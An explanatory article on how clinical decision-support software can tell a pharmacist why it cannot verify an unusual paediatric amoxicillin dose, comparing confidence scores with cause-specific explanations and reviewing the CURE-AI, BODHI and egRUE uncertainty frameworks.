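# Explaining Why an AI System Cannot Verify a Result: The Case of an Unusual Prescription Dose

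## The prescription case and what a confidence score leaves out

Clinical decision support is software that helps doctors, nurses and pharmacists make decisions about patients. Some of it checks prescriptions by comparing a drug order with the patient's record and with published doses, and raises an alert if it finds a mismatch. Newer systems use machine learning, and many can attach a number to an output that estimates how likely the output is to be right. Designers have to decide what the clinician sees when such a system cannot confirm a dose. They can show the number alone, or they can show what blocked the check, such as a dose above the usual range, an unrecorded reason for treatment, or two references that disagree.

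### An order for amoxicillin

In this invented example, a prescriber orders 800 mg of amoxicillin, a common penicillin antibiotic, by mouth twice daily for a child. The only weight in the child's record is 18 kg, recorded 14 months ago. The field for the indication, the condition the drug is meant to treat, is empty.

Clinicians usually dose children by body weight. Two 800 mg doses a day would give the 18 kg child 1,600 mg in total, or 88.9 mg per kilogram per day (mg/kg/day).

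The invented order is almost double the limit on the American drug label. The *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Amoxil, a brand of amoxicillin, gives 20 to 45 mg/kg/day for children over three months old (US Food and Drug Administration, May 2024). The upper figure is already the dose for severe infections, including those of the ear, nose and throat, and comes to 810 mg a day for an 18 kg child.

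Paediatricians use a different dose for ear infections. *Otitis Media (Acute)* (Jan, 2026) defines acute otitis media as a bacterial or viral infection of the middle ear. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) guideline, *The diagnosis and management of acute otitis media* (2013), covers children from 6 months through 12 years. *Otitis Media*, a review for family doctors, gives the guideline's dose as 80 to 90 mg/kg/day in two doses. For a child weighing 18 kg, that is 1,440 to 1,620 mg a day, so the order is within the range, 20 mg below the upper limit.

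The guideline is old, but Guideline Central's *AAP Diagnosis and Management of Acute Otitis Media Guideline Summary* (2013) still listed it when last updated in May 2026, and hospitals still prescribe at this level. Protocols from the University of Florida (2025) and Children's Wisconsin (*Acute Otitis Media (AOM) Clinical Guideline*, 2025) set the dose at 90 mg/kg/day. The University of Florida caps a single dose at 2,000 mg and Children's Wisconsin at 1,000 mg, so 800 mg is under both caps.

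The high dose has a pharmacological reason. *Antibiotic treatment of acute and recurrent otitis media in children*, an Italian consensus of several medical societies, explains that moving from 40–50 to 80–90 mg/kg/day raises the drug's concentration in the middle ear enough to work against strains of pneumococcus with intermediate resistance. The label of a related product, amoxicillin with clavulanate, also reports safety trials at 90 mg/kg/day of amoxicillin in children with ear infections, one of them with 521 patients. The database DrugCentral reproduces this label.

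So an unusual dose is not necessarily wrong, but this one could be. Half the dose, 400 mg twice daily, would give the child 44.4 mg/kg/day, just within the label's maximum. A prescriber who meant 800 mg a day but typed it into the box for a single dose would produce the same order as one who carefully chose the high dose.

The missing indication would help considerably to distinguish them, but it can be inferred from neither the drug's name nor the dose. CDC's *Outpatient Clinical Care for Pediatric Populations* lists amoxicillin as a first-line drug for bacterial sinusitis, strep throat and ear infections. Two further Italian consensus documents support high doses for other infections, and both prefer three doses a day to two. *Treatment of mild to moderate community-acquired pneumonia in previously healthy children* recommends 80 to 90 mg/kg/day, and *Treatment of sinusitis in children*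 recommends 90, on evidence its panel rates as very low quality. None of these high-dose recommendations applies to a sore throat, for which the label's 45 stands. A system that filled the empty field with "ear infection" because the dose fits an ear infection would be checking the dose against an indication it had inferred from that same dose.

The old weight is a smaller worry. Children grow, so the true dose is probably below 88.9 mg/kg/day. At 20 kg it would be exactly 80, the bottom of the guideline's range, and for a heavier child it would be a little low for an ear infection. But growth alone cannot reconcile the order with the label, because the child would have to weigh about 35.6 kg, nearly twice the recorded weight.

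A typical range is the set of doses that a reference source or past prescribing gives as usual for a particular drug, kind of patient and purpose. Without the purpose, there is no single range to compare with. The range also depends on the source, even when the purpose is known. *Antibiotic use and adherence to Finnish treatment guidelines* gives Finland's recommended dose for ear infection as 40 mg/kg/day at all ages, so a Finnish pharmacist could read "acute otitis media" on this order and still find the dose more than double the recommended one. References also contain mistakes. The AAP guideline first appeared with a dosage error in its text, and Stanford Medicine Children's Health's *Acute otitis media* (2025) cites the correction the journal printed in February 2014. A checking system that uses the uncorrected copy will repeat the error.

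### Who checks the order

Waikar (2025), in *An AI "Copilot" Can Reduce Prescription Errors That Put Patients at Risk*, describes how errors can enter when a prescriber writes a prescription, when the pharmacy processes it, and when someone gives the medicine. Daniel Tawfik, a Stanford paediatrician whom Waikar interviewed, gives examples: a physician makes a mistake and the pharmacy misses it, a pharmacist fills a correct prescription as something else, or a person typing by hand enters milligrams instead of micrograms. The defences are standard rules for writing directions, rule-based software, and verification by a pharmacist, which is slow and expensive. According to Waikar, prescription errors cause at least 1.5 million preventable adverse events a year in the United States, a figure that covers all kinds of prescription errors, not just those in children's doses.

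For the amoxicillin order, the pharmacist must check that 800 mg suits this child and that the bottle and directions will deliver 800 mg. The label lists liquid amoxicillin in two strengths, 200 mg and 400 mg per 5 mL. Each dose is 10 mL from the stronger bottle. If the pharmacy dispenses the weaker bottle with the same directions, the child gets 400 mg per dose, and no check of the original order would reveal the error.

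Verifying a result means confirming it against something independent of the system's own guess, such as a dosing reference or the patient's record. Getting the same answer from a second run of the same model does not count. Dividing 1,600 by 18 correctly is part of the work but verifies only the division. To verify this dose, the pharmacist, or the software on her behalf, needs a reliable weight, the indication, and a reference that gives a dose for that indication, but she currently has only the reference.

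Suppose the checking system can show her one of two outputs:

> 62% confidence.

> The dose is 88.9 mg/kg/day. The usual range ends at 45 mg/kg/day, and the order gives no indication.

With the first, she can approve the order, refuse it, or repeat the whole check: the drug, the weight, the arithmetic, the allergies, the reference. The number gives her no reason to start with any one of these. With the second, she can ring the prescriber and ask what the child has. If it is an ear infection, she opens the AAP guideline, finds 80 to 90, and only has to confirm the weight. If it is a sore throat, she asks about the dose. If the prescriber rereads the order and realises that 800 mg was meant for the whole day, they have caught a twofold overdose.

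The second output gives her somewhere to start, but it still needs improvement. For example, it doesn't say how old the weight measurement is. Whether real pharmacists make the call after seeing such a sentence is an empirical question, and most of the trials tested scores or general explanations rather than a specific reason to doubt a dose.

### What the number means

A confidence score is a single number that gives the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. To interpret it, a reader has to know what the output is. If an order is marked only "62% confidence", the system could be estimating a 62% chance that the dose is appropriate or a 62% chance that it is too high.

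Suppose the designers have fixed that, and the score refers to the dose being appropriate. The next thing to ask of it is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Take all the outputs to which the system gave 80%. If 80 out of every 100 turn out to be correct, the system is calibrated at that level; if only 60 do, it is overconfident. In symbols, for every score *s* that the system gives,

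P(output is right | score = *s*) = *s*.

Calibration is a property of groups of outputs. It is worth having, but a calibrated system can still be nearly useless. If 95 of every 100 orders at a pharmacy are right, software that assigns 95% confidence to every order is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the five that are wrong.

In *The hidden dangers of AI confidence scores in healthcare*, Smith-Elion, a product executive at the health-data company Arcadia, warns that language models used in healthcare might produce poorly calibrated scores, which do not correspond to true likelihoods. He also believes that confidence scores can discourage users from thinking critically about what they read, which is why he leaves them out of the systems he designs. This is a vendor's opinion, without data of his own, and his claim that scores derive from statistical confidence intervals is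 wrong for most machine learning. His worry about calibration is fair, but a better-calibrated score would not solve the pharmacist's problem.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 100 orders like the amoxicillin one all have an empty indication field and a score of 62%, and 62 of the doses are right. The score is perfectly calibrated. Someone then fills in the indications. Sixty of the children have a condition for which guidelines recommend the high dose, and the dose is right for 57 of them. The other 40 have something else, and the dose is right for only 5 of them. The total is still 62, but the chance that the dose is right is now 95% for a child in the first group and 12.5% for a child in the second. The 62% was an average across both groups, which could not be told apart without the indication, and one phone call would have supplied it.

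A different 100 orders could have the same score for another reason. Suppose every order includes the indication and a recent weight, but two references that the hospital trusts list different doses. A panel of specialists later judges 62 of the 100 doses right, so the score is as well calibrated as before. Calling to ask for the indication would not help, because it is already on the order. The pharmacist needs someone to decide which reference the hospital follows. She would see 62% in both cases, and she could not tell them apart even if the score were more accurate.

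Smith-Elion suggests showing how often similar predictions have been accurate in a given population instead. That would be more honest than an unchecked percentage, but it is the same kind of information as a calibrated score, so the pharmacist would be no better able to judge this prescription.

Fan (2025) argues in *Position Paper* that methods for estimating uncertainty in medical AI produce a figure without explaining why a prediction is uncertain or where the uncertainty comes from, while the usual methods for explaining predictions leave out how reliable the predictions are. His example is a surgeon who wants to know whether the doubt comes from too little data on patients of a certain kind, a flaw in the image, or the model itself. Fan is arguing for a research programme and does not test whether surgeons make better decisions when they know the source of the doubt. His argument fits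 the amoxicillin order closely, since each source of doubt calls for a different remedy.

### Checking an order and proposing a dose

So far a person has chosen the dose and the system has checked it, but some systems also write part of the prescription. Waikar describes MEDIC, a language model that researchers from Stanford and Amazon built to turn a doctor's instructions into directions for the patient. MEDIC does not choose doses, but its testers still needed a judge other than the model, so they had pharmacists check its output for clinical errors. Other language models made between 50% and 400% more errors than MEDIC. In Amazon Pharmacy's production system, MEDIC cut near-misses by about a third. Near-misses are mistakes that pharmacists' audits are supposed to catch before patients receive the directions.

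Now suppose the system itself proposes 800 mg twice daily for the 18 kg child, with the indication field still empty, and then cannot verify the dose. The screen might look much as it did when a prescriber wrote the order, but the prescriber almost certainly knew the indication and could explain the dose. Nobody had a reason for the system's dose, which came from an assumed condition or a pattern in past orders. The useful question now is what condition the child has. Once someone answers it, the system should work out the dose again from scratch instead of defending its first proposal.

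An independent check is also harder to get when the system proposes the dose itself. A system that learned from a hospital's past orders can usefully compare a prescriber's dose with those orders, because the prescriber is a separate source. If it compares its own proposal with the same orders, it will tend to find the proposal typical, because it based the proposal on them. To check its own proposal independently, it needs a dosing reference or a person.

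Doubting a dose also has different consequences depending on whether a prescriber has ordered it or the system is proposing it. An order is a clinical decision already made, and holding it up may delay treatment for a sick child who needs precisely this dose. With a proposal, no decision has been made yet, so the system can leave the dose blank until the prescriber enters the indication, which takes a few seconds.

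## Finding what prevents verification

A system has to find what blocked a check before it can tell a pharmacist. For a prescribed dose, the possible causes are few enough to list. The table below has eight, with examples based on the amoxicillin order or slightly changed versions of it. A hospital will probably find more.

### Eight causes and who can resolve them

| Cause | Dosing example | What would resolve it | Who can supply that |
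|---|---|---|---|
| Dose outside the reference range | 88.9 mg/kg/day, against a label maximum of 45 | A reason for the high dose, or a corrected order | Prescriber |
| Missing or outdated patient data | The only weight is 14 months old | A new weight | Nurse or parent |
| Unknown indication | The field is empty | The diagnosis | Prescriber, or the notes from the visit |
| Ambiguous units or order text | "10 mL twice daily" with no strength, which could mean 400 mg or 800 mg per dose | The dose in milligrams | Prescriber |
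| Sources that disagree | For an ear infection, 40 mg/kg/day in Finland and 80 to 90 in the United States | A decision on which source the hospital follows | The hospital's drug committee, or a senior pharmacist in the meantime |
| A patient unlike those the system was built on | A child with kidney failure, checked by a model that learned from orders for otherwise healthy children | A dosing reference for kidney failure | Specialist pharmacist or kidney specialist |
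| A reference that could not be reached | The dosing database does not respond | A working connection or another copy | Technical staff, or a pharmacist with the other copy |
| An unstable model output | Five readings of one order give 800 mg per dose three times and 800 mg per day twice | A fixed rule for reading the order, or a person who reads it | Pharmacist now, developers later |

Of the eight causes, only a dose outside the range is a finding. The other seven are gaps or faults in the check. If the record held a recent weight and a diagnosis of strep throat, the check of the amoxicillin order would be complete. The dose would be too high, and the prescriber would have to change or justify it. Because the indication is missing, "above the range" is only a provisional result, and the pharmacist needs to know why.

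Language models can give different answers to the same input, but runs can also disagree because the text is ambiguous. If an order reads "10 mL twice daily" and omits the strength, the runs may disagree because the order has two reasonable readings, so it makes sense to check the text before blaming the model. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* measures stability across repeated runs separately from the probability a model assigns to its own words and from the certainty its wording expresses. The separation is useful because a model can sound certain on every run and still give two different doses. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a model can misread an order the same way every time.

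An unfamiliar kind of patient is harder to notice, because every field may be filled in. In *Beyond overconfidence*, Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues (2026) describe a largely fictional system, HECTOR, that reads a 78-year-old's chest X-ray and gives a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs. When the doctor asks about its uncertainty, it discloses that its training data came mostly from younger patients. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* describes a more worrying case, in which a model returns a probability of 0.94 although its scores are systematically wrong for a group of patients outside its training data. The same could happen with the child in kidney failure, and the pharmacist could not tell from the score. The designer has to add a separate check that compares the patient with the people in the training data.

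An unreachable reference can also go unnoticed. If the software raises no alert because the database is down, the screen may look the same as after a successful check. Greengrass (2026) similarly argues in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that clinicians making a diagnosis must not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the disease is absent. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* describes a safeguard that tags every statement about a drug dose with its source document and section, then uses a checker to find untagged statements. This would expose a dose with no reference, but not a misprint in the reference itself.

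### Uncertainty that more information can reduce

Researchers commonly distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation that remains even when the information is complete. The empty indication field creates epistemic uncertainty, since the prescriber can fill it in. Uncertainty about how quickly the child will recover on a correct dose is partly aleatoric, because two children with the same weight, diagnosis and dose can respond differently, and their records may not explain why.

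Distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can stop people from searching for information that doesn't exist. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends collecting more data, consulting an expert or avoiding an automated decision when the uncertainty is epistemic, and accepting the variation and managing the risk when it is aleatoric. It also reports that most clinical AI systems merge the two into one confidence score. In medical imaging, coloured overlays meant to mark areas needing a doctor's attention often reflect gaps in the model's training, and doctors can mistake them for signs of a medically difficult case.

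Aleatoric variation in how children respond to amoxicillin does not prevent verification of a dose. The pharmacist has to establish whether 88.9 mg/kg/day is a recommended dose for this child's condition, not whether the drug will work. A system that withheld verification because of this variation would never verify an amoxicillin order.

The division is also too coarse to help anyone decide what to do. "Epistemic uncertainty is high" would be true if the patient's recorded weight were old, a field were empty, two guidelines conflicted or a database had crashed. The first problem requires weighing the patient again, the second a phone call, the third a committee and the fourth a technician.

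Some causes also fit the division badly. Fan starts from a medical classification with a third source of uncertainty, ambiguity, which covers conflicting information, such as two radiologists reading one image differently. When he applies medical uncertainty to AI, his three categories are noise in the data, gaps in the model's knowledge, and patients who differ from the training data. These categories leave out ambiguity, where a disagreement between the Finnish and American doses would most obviously belong.

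Unstable output is also hard to classify. The variation between runs can be random, which makes it look aleatoric, but developers can remove much of it by having ordinary software do the calculation. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on what people are willing to measure. For example, some variation that seems irreducible becomes known once a blood test shows how much of a drug has reached a patient's bloodstream.

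A designer also cannot assume that software will correctly distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* warns that common approximate methods do not guarantee that an epistemic score reflects the evidence behind it.

### Which gap would change the verdict

The amoxicillin order has two obvious gaps, an old weight and a missing indication. Both are epistemic, and a system could list them. But a sensitivity test, which recalculates with a different input to see whether the conclusion changes, shows that one matters more than the other.

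The next table divides the 1,600 mg a day by four weights. The last, 35.6 kg, is the weight at which the dose would equal the label's limit. The table also shows whether the dose is below, within or above the range for each of two possible indications.

| | 18 kg | 20 kg | 22 kg | 35.6 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose in mg/kg/day | 88.9 | 80.0 | 72.7 | 44.9 |
| Strep throat (label, up to 45) | Above | Above | Above | Within |
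| Ear infection (American guideline, 80 to 90) | Within | Within | Below | Below |

The dose is too high for strep throat at any plausible weight for the child, but it isn't too high for an ear infection, even when calculated with the old weight.

The system should therefore first report the missing information that would change the verdict. For the amoxicillin order, that is the indication. The system can mention the missing weight second, or wait until the indication is known.

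To apply the rule, the system needs a set of plausible values for each gap. For the weight, it could use the growth-chart range for children of the same age and sex. For the indication, it could use the conditions for which its references recommend amoxicillin. These values must not come from the dose. The system then tries the values for one gap while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the verdict changes.

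The system has no verdict to test until it has reached a reference and settled what the order says. It therefore has to check first for a failed database connection or an ambiguous dose.

The system should also repeat the test after each answer. Suppose the prescriber replies that the child has an ear infection. The child's weight, which made no difference before, now matters because the dose would be slightly too low for a child over 20 kg. A new weight would show whether the dose is high enough.

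Changing one input at a time can miss gaps that matter only together. If the recorded weight were 15 kg, the same order would be 106.7 mg/kg/day. Knowing that the patient had an ear infection would not be enough to bring the order within range, because 106.7 is above the guideline's limit of 90. Correcting the weight to 18 kg would not be enough either, because the resulting 88.9 is above the label's limit of 45. With both changes, the order is within the guideline's range. A system that tested each gap separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. It should also test pairs, and report both gaps when the verdict depends on both.

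Sometimes the missing information doesn't matter. If the order were for 3,000 mg twice daily, the 18 kg child would get 333 mg/kg/day. The child would have to weigh 66.7 kg to bring that down even to 90 mg/kg/day. The indication field might still be empty, but the system should lead with the dose, because it is far too high for any of the conditions in question. A message that began with the empty field would send the pharmacist to look for a detail that couldn't justify the dose.

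The rule is a design argument based on arithmetic, and it still needs a trial with pharmacists. It does fit Greengrass's view that a useful explanation should help the clinician distinguish between alternatives, show which evidence supports or weakens them, and identify missing information.

### CURE-AI

*CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) proposes a framework for using a system's uncertainty to decide what to do next. It is meant to let clinicians ask why the system is uncertain, which component is responsible, and what new evidence, if any, would reduce the uncertainty. The components are the stages a case passes through: the patient data, the predictive model, the method that attributes the prediction to particular inputs, the retrieved medical knowledge, and the language model that writes the text.

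Missing data at an early stage affects the later stages. For example, a missing laboratory result can make the prediction unstable, which can then lead the language model to write something false. Zikos and colleagues therefore want each stage to pass on a record of missing data along with its output. If the language model receives only the final prediction, it has no information about which input was missing.

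Five rules connect the type of uncertainty to an action. The rule for missing data is

IF (U_epi > τ_epi) AND (D_missing is not empty), THEN acquire D_missing,

where U_epi is the epistemic uncertainty, τ_epi is a threshold that each hospital sets, and D_missing is the set of absent inputs. In other words, if the uncertainty is high and something is missing, the system requests it.

An invented case illustrates the other rules. A 65-year-old with diabetes and kidney disease arrives at hospital confused. Data from the patient's glucose monitor and a set of blood tests are missing, so the system requests them before it recommends treatment. The blood tests show that the patient's kidneys are getting worse, and the standard insulin dose now conflicts with the hospital's kidney protocol. The system flags the conflict and proposes an adjusted dose. It still cannot predict the patient's exact glucose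 response, but the data are complete, so it treats the remaining variation as biological and suggests no more tests. Because a wrong insulin dose could cause dangerously low blood sugar, it leaves the final decision to the clinician. It also prompts a follow-up, since one glucose reading cannot show whether the new dose works.

Under the missing-data rule, the system would correctly request the indication for the amoxicillin order. It would not request a current weight, because the record contains a weight from 14 months ago and so weight is not in D_missing. If several inputs were missing, the system would request them all without ranking them. A designer could fix both problems by counting outdated values as missing and using the sensitivity test to decide which to request first.

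A larger omission is the case where two dosing references disagree and the hospital has chosen neither. The protocol rule covers only a clash between the model's output and a mandatory hospital protocol. The rule also needs clarification. Zikos and colleagues write that the system should alert a clinician when following the protocol might endanger the patient, but their formula tests the risk of the model's own output. Anyone who builds the system will have to decide which risk to calculate.

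CURE-AI is a proposal. Zikos and colleagues state that they have not validated it empirically, that their equations are not meant for calculating uncertainty, and that the insulin case is hypothetical. They recommend a simulation on past patient records, followed by a usability study with clinicians. They say the framework needs revision if clinicians who use CURE-AI order as many inappropriate tests or break protocols as often as those who use standard systems.

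### BODHI and the Epistemic Virtue Score

BODHI is a framework from MIT Critical Data, an international research consortium, for making medical AI more willing to ask questions and admit its limits. Unlike CURE-AI, part of it has been tested in an experiment. *Beyond overconfidence*, a conceptual paper by Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, sets out the idea. *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, by Arslan and colleagues (2026), then tests a version that works through prompts, the written instructions given to a language model.

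The Brighter Side's *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI* explains that this version uses the model twice. In the first pass, the model classifies the task, estimates its uncertainty, identifies missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any danger signs. In the second, it uses that analysis to write the reply the clinician sees. A grid called the Virtue Activation Matrix sets the tone of the reply according to the model's confidence and the complexity of the case. A simple case with high confidence leads to "proceed and monitor", while a complex case with low confidence goes to a human expert.

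The developers have changed the grid's axes. *Beyond overconfidence* uses complexity and clinical stakes, whereas Critical Data's later *BODHI Framework* includes confidence. This matters for the amoxicillin order, which is clinically simple and probably not life-threatening. The earlier grid could class the order as routine and prompt very little, even with the indication missing. With confidence as an axis, the order could fall into the "Clarify & Review" quadrant, which suits it much better.

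Arslan and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on 200 difficult written medical cases from HealthBench Hard, using five random seeds. With BODHI, the share of replies that included appropriate clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0% to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Overall quality scores improved much less. According to The Brighter Side, GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 2.5% to 19.1% and GPT-4o-mini's from 0% to 2.2%, while both models lost about 12 percentage points on communication quality. The researchers regard that loss as an expected result of hedging and asking questions.

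The rise in questions is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the first pass requires the model to write clarifying questions. Much of the increase may only show that the model followed its instructions. A pharmacist needs the question whose answer would change the verdict. For the amoxicillin order, "Does the child have any allergies?" is an appropriate question, but the answer would not resolve the doubt about the dose.

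MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes the Epistemic Virtue Score, which it attributes to Janan Arslan and Kurt Benke of the University of Melbourne, as a check on whether a model's confidence suits the uncertainty and complexity of the case. If the confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can pause, flag the mismatch, and request a specific test, ask for a piece of the patient's history, or recommend a specialist.

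That is close to what the amoxicillin order needs, but evidence for the score is missing. MIT News describes its purpose without a formula, and the abstract of the BODHI experiment reports no separate result for it. Even a good score could not verify a dose, because the model would still be checking its own work. *BODHI*, the developers' package page on PyPI, promises specific advice, including dosages, instead of vague advice. Better instructions may well produce a more specific dose, but they do not supply a dosing reference to check it against.

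Critical Data marks the curiosity and humility modules as "validated", although the same page calls the results preliminary. Maximin Lange, one of the developers, points out in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that the researchers have tested BODHI only on written cases. Its effects on working clinicians and on dose checks are unknown.

A more demanding test would limit how much information a model can request. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) uses such a design for cancer cases. Each of 32 models starts with a brief description of a patient and may request one more piece of information per turn. After every round, the researchers compare its diagnosis and treatment recommendations with a reference standard. A dosing version could start with the amoxicillin order and allow a single request.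 A model that asked for the child's weight would still not know whether the dose was a treatment for an ear infection or an overdose.

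## Tracing uncertainty to its inputs in a statistical model

A written dose-range rule needs no extra method to explain it. Pharmacy software might contain this one:

IF age > 3 months AND dose > 45 mg/kg/day AND indication is not "acute otitis media", THEN raise an alert.

For the amoxicillin order, the software compares 88.9 with 45, finds the indication field empty, and raises the alert. Because the comparison is the reason for the alert, the programmer only has to display it. The rule may be out of date or badly chosen, but a pharmacist who reads it can judge that for herself.

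A learned model has no such line to display. Suppose a hospital trains a neural network on several years of children's orders and the pharmacists' decisions to approve or change them. The network estimates the probability that a pharmacist would approve a new order. It may pick up patterns that nobody has written a rule for, which is the reason to build it. But it reaches its 62% by multiplying and adding the inputs thousands of times, using numbers set during training, and none of those steps corresponds to "the dose is above 45". Someone has to work back from the output to the inputs, and different methods give different answers.

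Most feature attribution methods explain a model's prediction by dividing it among the inputs. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) argue in *Getting a CLUE* that when the model is uncertain, we should explain the uncertainty instead. An uncertain prediction may depend as much on chance factors in training, such as the random numbers the network started from, as on the patient's data, and those factors distort any explanation of the prediction.

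### How egRUE divides the uncertainty

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) developed the Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate (egRUE), which applies feature attribution to uncertainty in medical diagnosis. Their co-author Fan had earlier called for methods of this kind. They are due to present egRUE at a data-mining conference in November 2026.

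In the prediction model, an encoder compresses the inputs into a small set of numbers, and a predictor turns those numbers into the output. Wang and colleagues add a decoder that reconstructs the original inputs from the compressed numbers. The decoder learns from the same cases as the predictor, so it should reconstruct an order less accurately when the order doesn't resemble those cases. The method assumes that the predictor also does worse on unfamiliar cases, so a poor reconstruction would suggest a poor prediction.

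For input *j*, the reconstruction error is

ε_j = |x_j − x̂_j|,

where x_j is the value in the order and x̂_j is the value the decoder rebuilds. An older measure, RUE, simply adds up these errors. It therefore treats every input as equally important, although the model may rely heavily on the dose and hardly at all on the child's age. egRUE corrects this by giving each input an importance weight.

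The importance weights come from expected gradients, a method for attributing a prediction to its inputs. A gradient, or slope, measures how much the prediction changes when one input changes slightly. For each input, Wang and colleagues calculate

φ_j = average over past cases *i* of (x_j − x_ij) × (slope of the prediction for input *j* at case *i*),

where x_ij is the value of input *j* in past case *i*.

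For example, suppose we use only two past orders, at 40 and 50 mg/kg/day, and each extra mg/kg/day lowers the probability of approval by 0.01 at the first and by 0.02 at the second. The amoxicillin order is 48.9 mg/kg/day above the first and 38.9 above the second. Multiplying each difference by the corresponding change in probability gives −0.489 and −0.778. Their average, −0.63, is the value of φ for the dose.

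To get the importance weights, divide the size of each φ by the total size of all of them:

ω_j = |φ_j| / (|φ_1| + … + |φ_J|).

If body weight had a φ of 0.32 and age 0.11, the three importance weights would be about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The uncertainty is then the weighted sum of the reconstruction errors:

egRUE = ω_1ε_1 + ω_2ε_2 + … + ω_Jε_J.

Each term in the sum is one input's contribution to the uncertainty, so the same calculation gives both the total and its breakdown by input. The next table completes the example with invented errors, expressed on a common scale so that kilograms and months can be compared.

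| Input | Reconstruction error | Importance weight | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose per kg | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 92% |
| Body weight | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 6% |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 100% |

The importance weights raise the dose's share of the total from 80% to 92%, because the model also relies on the dose most.

The 92% is a share of the uncertainty, though it is easy to misread as the probability that the dose is wrong. It also doesn't show whether the dose is high or low. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so a dose that was far too low could produce the same 0.48. A designer could restore this information by showing the rebuilt dose beside the ordered one. If the decoder rebuilt 88.9 as 50, the pharmacist would know that the order was high compared with past orders, though 50 would not be a recommended dose.

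The formula for φ has a subtler problem. Wang and colleagues define it using slopes from the past cases, not the new one, so the importance of the dose reflects how the model behaves around ordinary doses. The model may behave differently at 88.9.

### The gap that gets no share

The amoxicillin order can't be verified because its indication is missing. egRUE assigns no share of the uncertainty to the indication, which isn't one of the invented model's three inputs. The shares add up to 100% whatever the inputs are, so the result doesn't show that something else is missing. An experienced pharmacist who saw "dose per kg: 92%" would probably think of the indication herself, but the model would have shown her only that the dose is unusual.

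Making the indication an input would not necessarily fix this. If prescribers had left the field blank in nine out of ten past orders, the decoder would learn to reconstruct a blank almost perfectly. The reconstruction error and the indication's share would then both be near zero, however much the model relied on the field. It is safer to have ordinary software check for a blank before the model runs.

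Inputs calculated from other inputs also make uncertainty harder to trace. If a nurse typed the child's weight as 8 kg instead of 18, the order would come to 200 mg/kg/day. A tracing method could then attribute much of the uncertainty to dose per kilogram, even though the prescriber's 800 mg was correct and only the weight was wrong.

Wang and colleagues also prove that an input the model does not use gets a share of zero, a property they call sensitivity. This is right for an explanation of the model, since an unused input cannot have influenced the output, but it is less reassuring for someone checking a prescription. If the hospital's network had learned to ignore age, an impossible age on an order would not add to the uncertainty.

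### A smoker with an uncertain diagnosis

In the paper's own example, a lung cancer screening model wrongly predicts that a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks has the disease. The model's uncertainty is 0.916, of which "Smoker" contributes 0.48, sex 0.24, alcohol 0.11 and age 0.07. The remaining inputs contribute almost nothing. An oncologist who read this said that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough and that one had to know how much the man smoked.

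This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone designing a dose check, because the attribution led a specialist to a specific missing fact. But the amount smoked was not an input, so egRUE could only point to a related one, and the oncologist had to identify what was missing. The second-largest contribution came from the patient's sex, which does not suggest anything to measure or correct. Wang and colleagues hope that such explanations will show clinicians which tests to prioritise, but an input can account for a large share of the uncertainty even when no useful test exists.

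The man's body mass index is 17.7, below the usual underweight threshold of 18.5, yet Wang and colleagues describe it as good, and it contributes 0.00 to the uncertainty. A doctor might well ask about his weight before asking how many cigarettes he smokes.

### The benchmarks

Wang and colleagues compared egRUE with other uncertainty measures on four diagnostic tasks: predicting lung and colorectal cancer from Singaporean health records, reading retinal scans, and classifying blood cells. Most tasks in a prescription check would resemble the two cancer tasks, where the data are rows of numbers and categories.

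The simplest rival is entropy, which uses only the probabilities the model already produces:

H = −Σ p log p.

With two possible outcomes, entropy peaks at 1 bit when the odds are 50/50 and falls to zero when the model gives one outcome a probability of 100%. A 62% score has an entropy of 0.96 bits, so by this measure the model's uncertainty is close to the maximum. Entropy takes very little computation, but it doesn't show why the model is uncertain.

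The table gives the results for the two cancer tasks. The correlation measures how closely uncertainty follows the size of the model's error. The second row is the chance that a wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a correct one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third row is the share of wrong predictions among the cases with the lowest uncertainty under each measure.

| | Lung: egRUE | Lung: entropy | Colorectal: egRUE | Colorectal: entropy |
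|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with error | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.602 | 0.703 |
| Ranking wrong above correct | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Wrong among the most certain | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.000 |

On colorectal cancer, entropy correlated better with error than egRUE did and tied with it on ranking, and the model made no errors on the cases entropy rated most certain. On lung cancer egRUE was ahead, but its lead in correlation was 0.012, while the results varied by more than 0.1 between runs. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that egRUE "consistently outperforms existing uncertainty estimation methods". The gains they quote, such as 151% to 330% in correlation, are relative to deep ensembles, which train several networks and measure their disagreement. Deep ensembles did badly here. On colorectal cancer their correlation with error was −0.262, so their uncertainty estimates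 tended to be lower where the model was more wrong.

egRUE did much better on images. It had the highest correlation with error on both tasks, 0.439 for retinal scans and 0.552 for blood cells. However, Wang and colleagues had added images from other collections to these test sets, to see how the measures coped with unfamiliar data. Half of the blood-cell test images came from a second collection. That is a reasonable thing to test, but it favours a method that works by detecting unfamiliarity.

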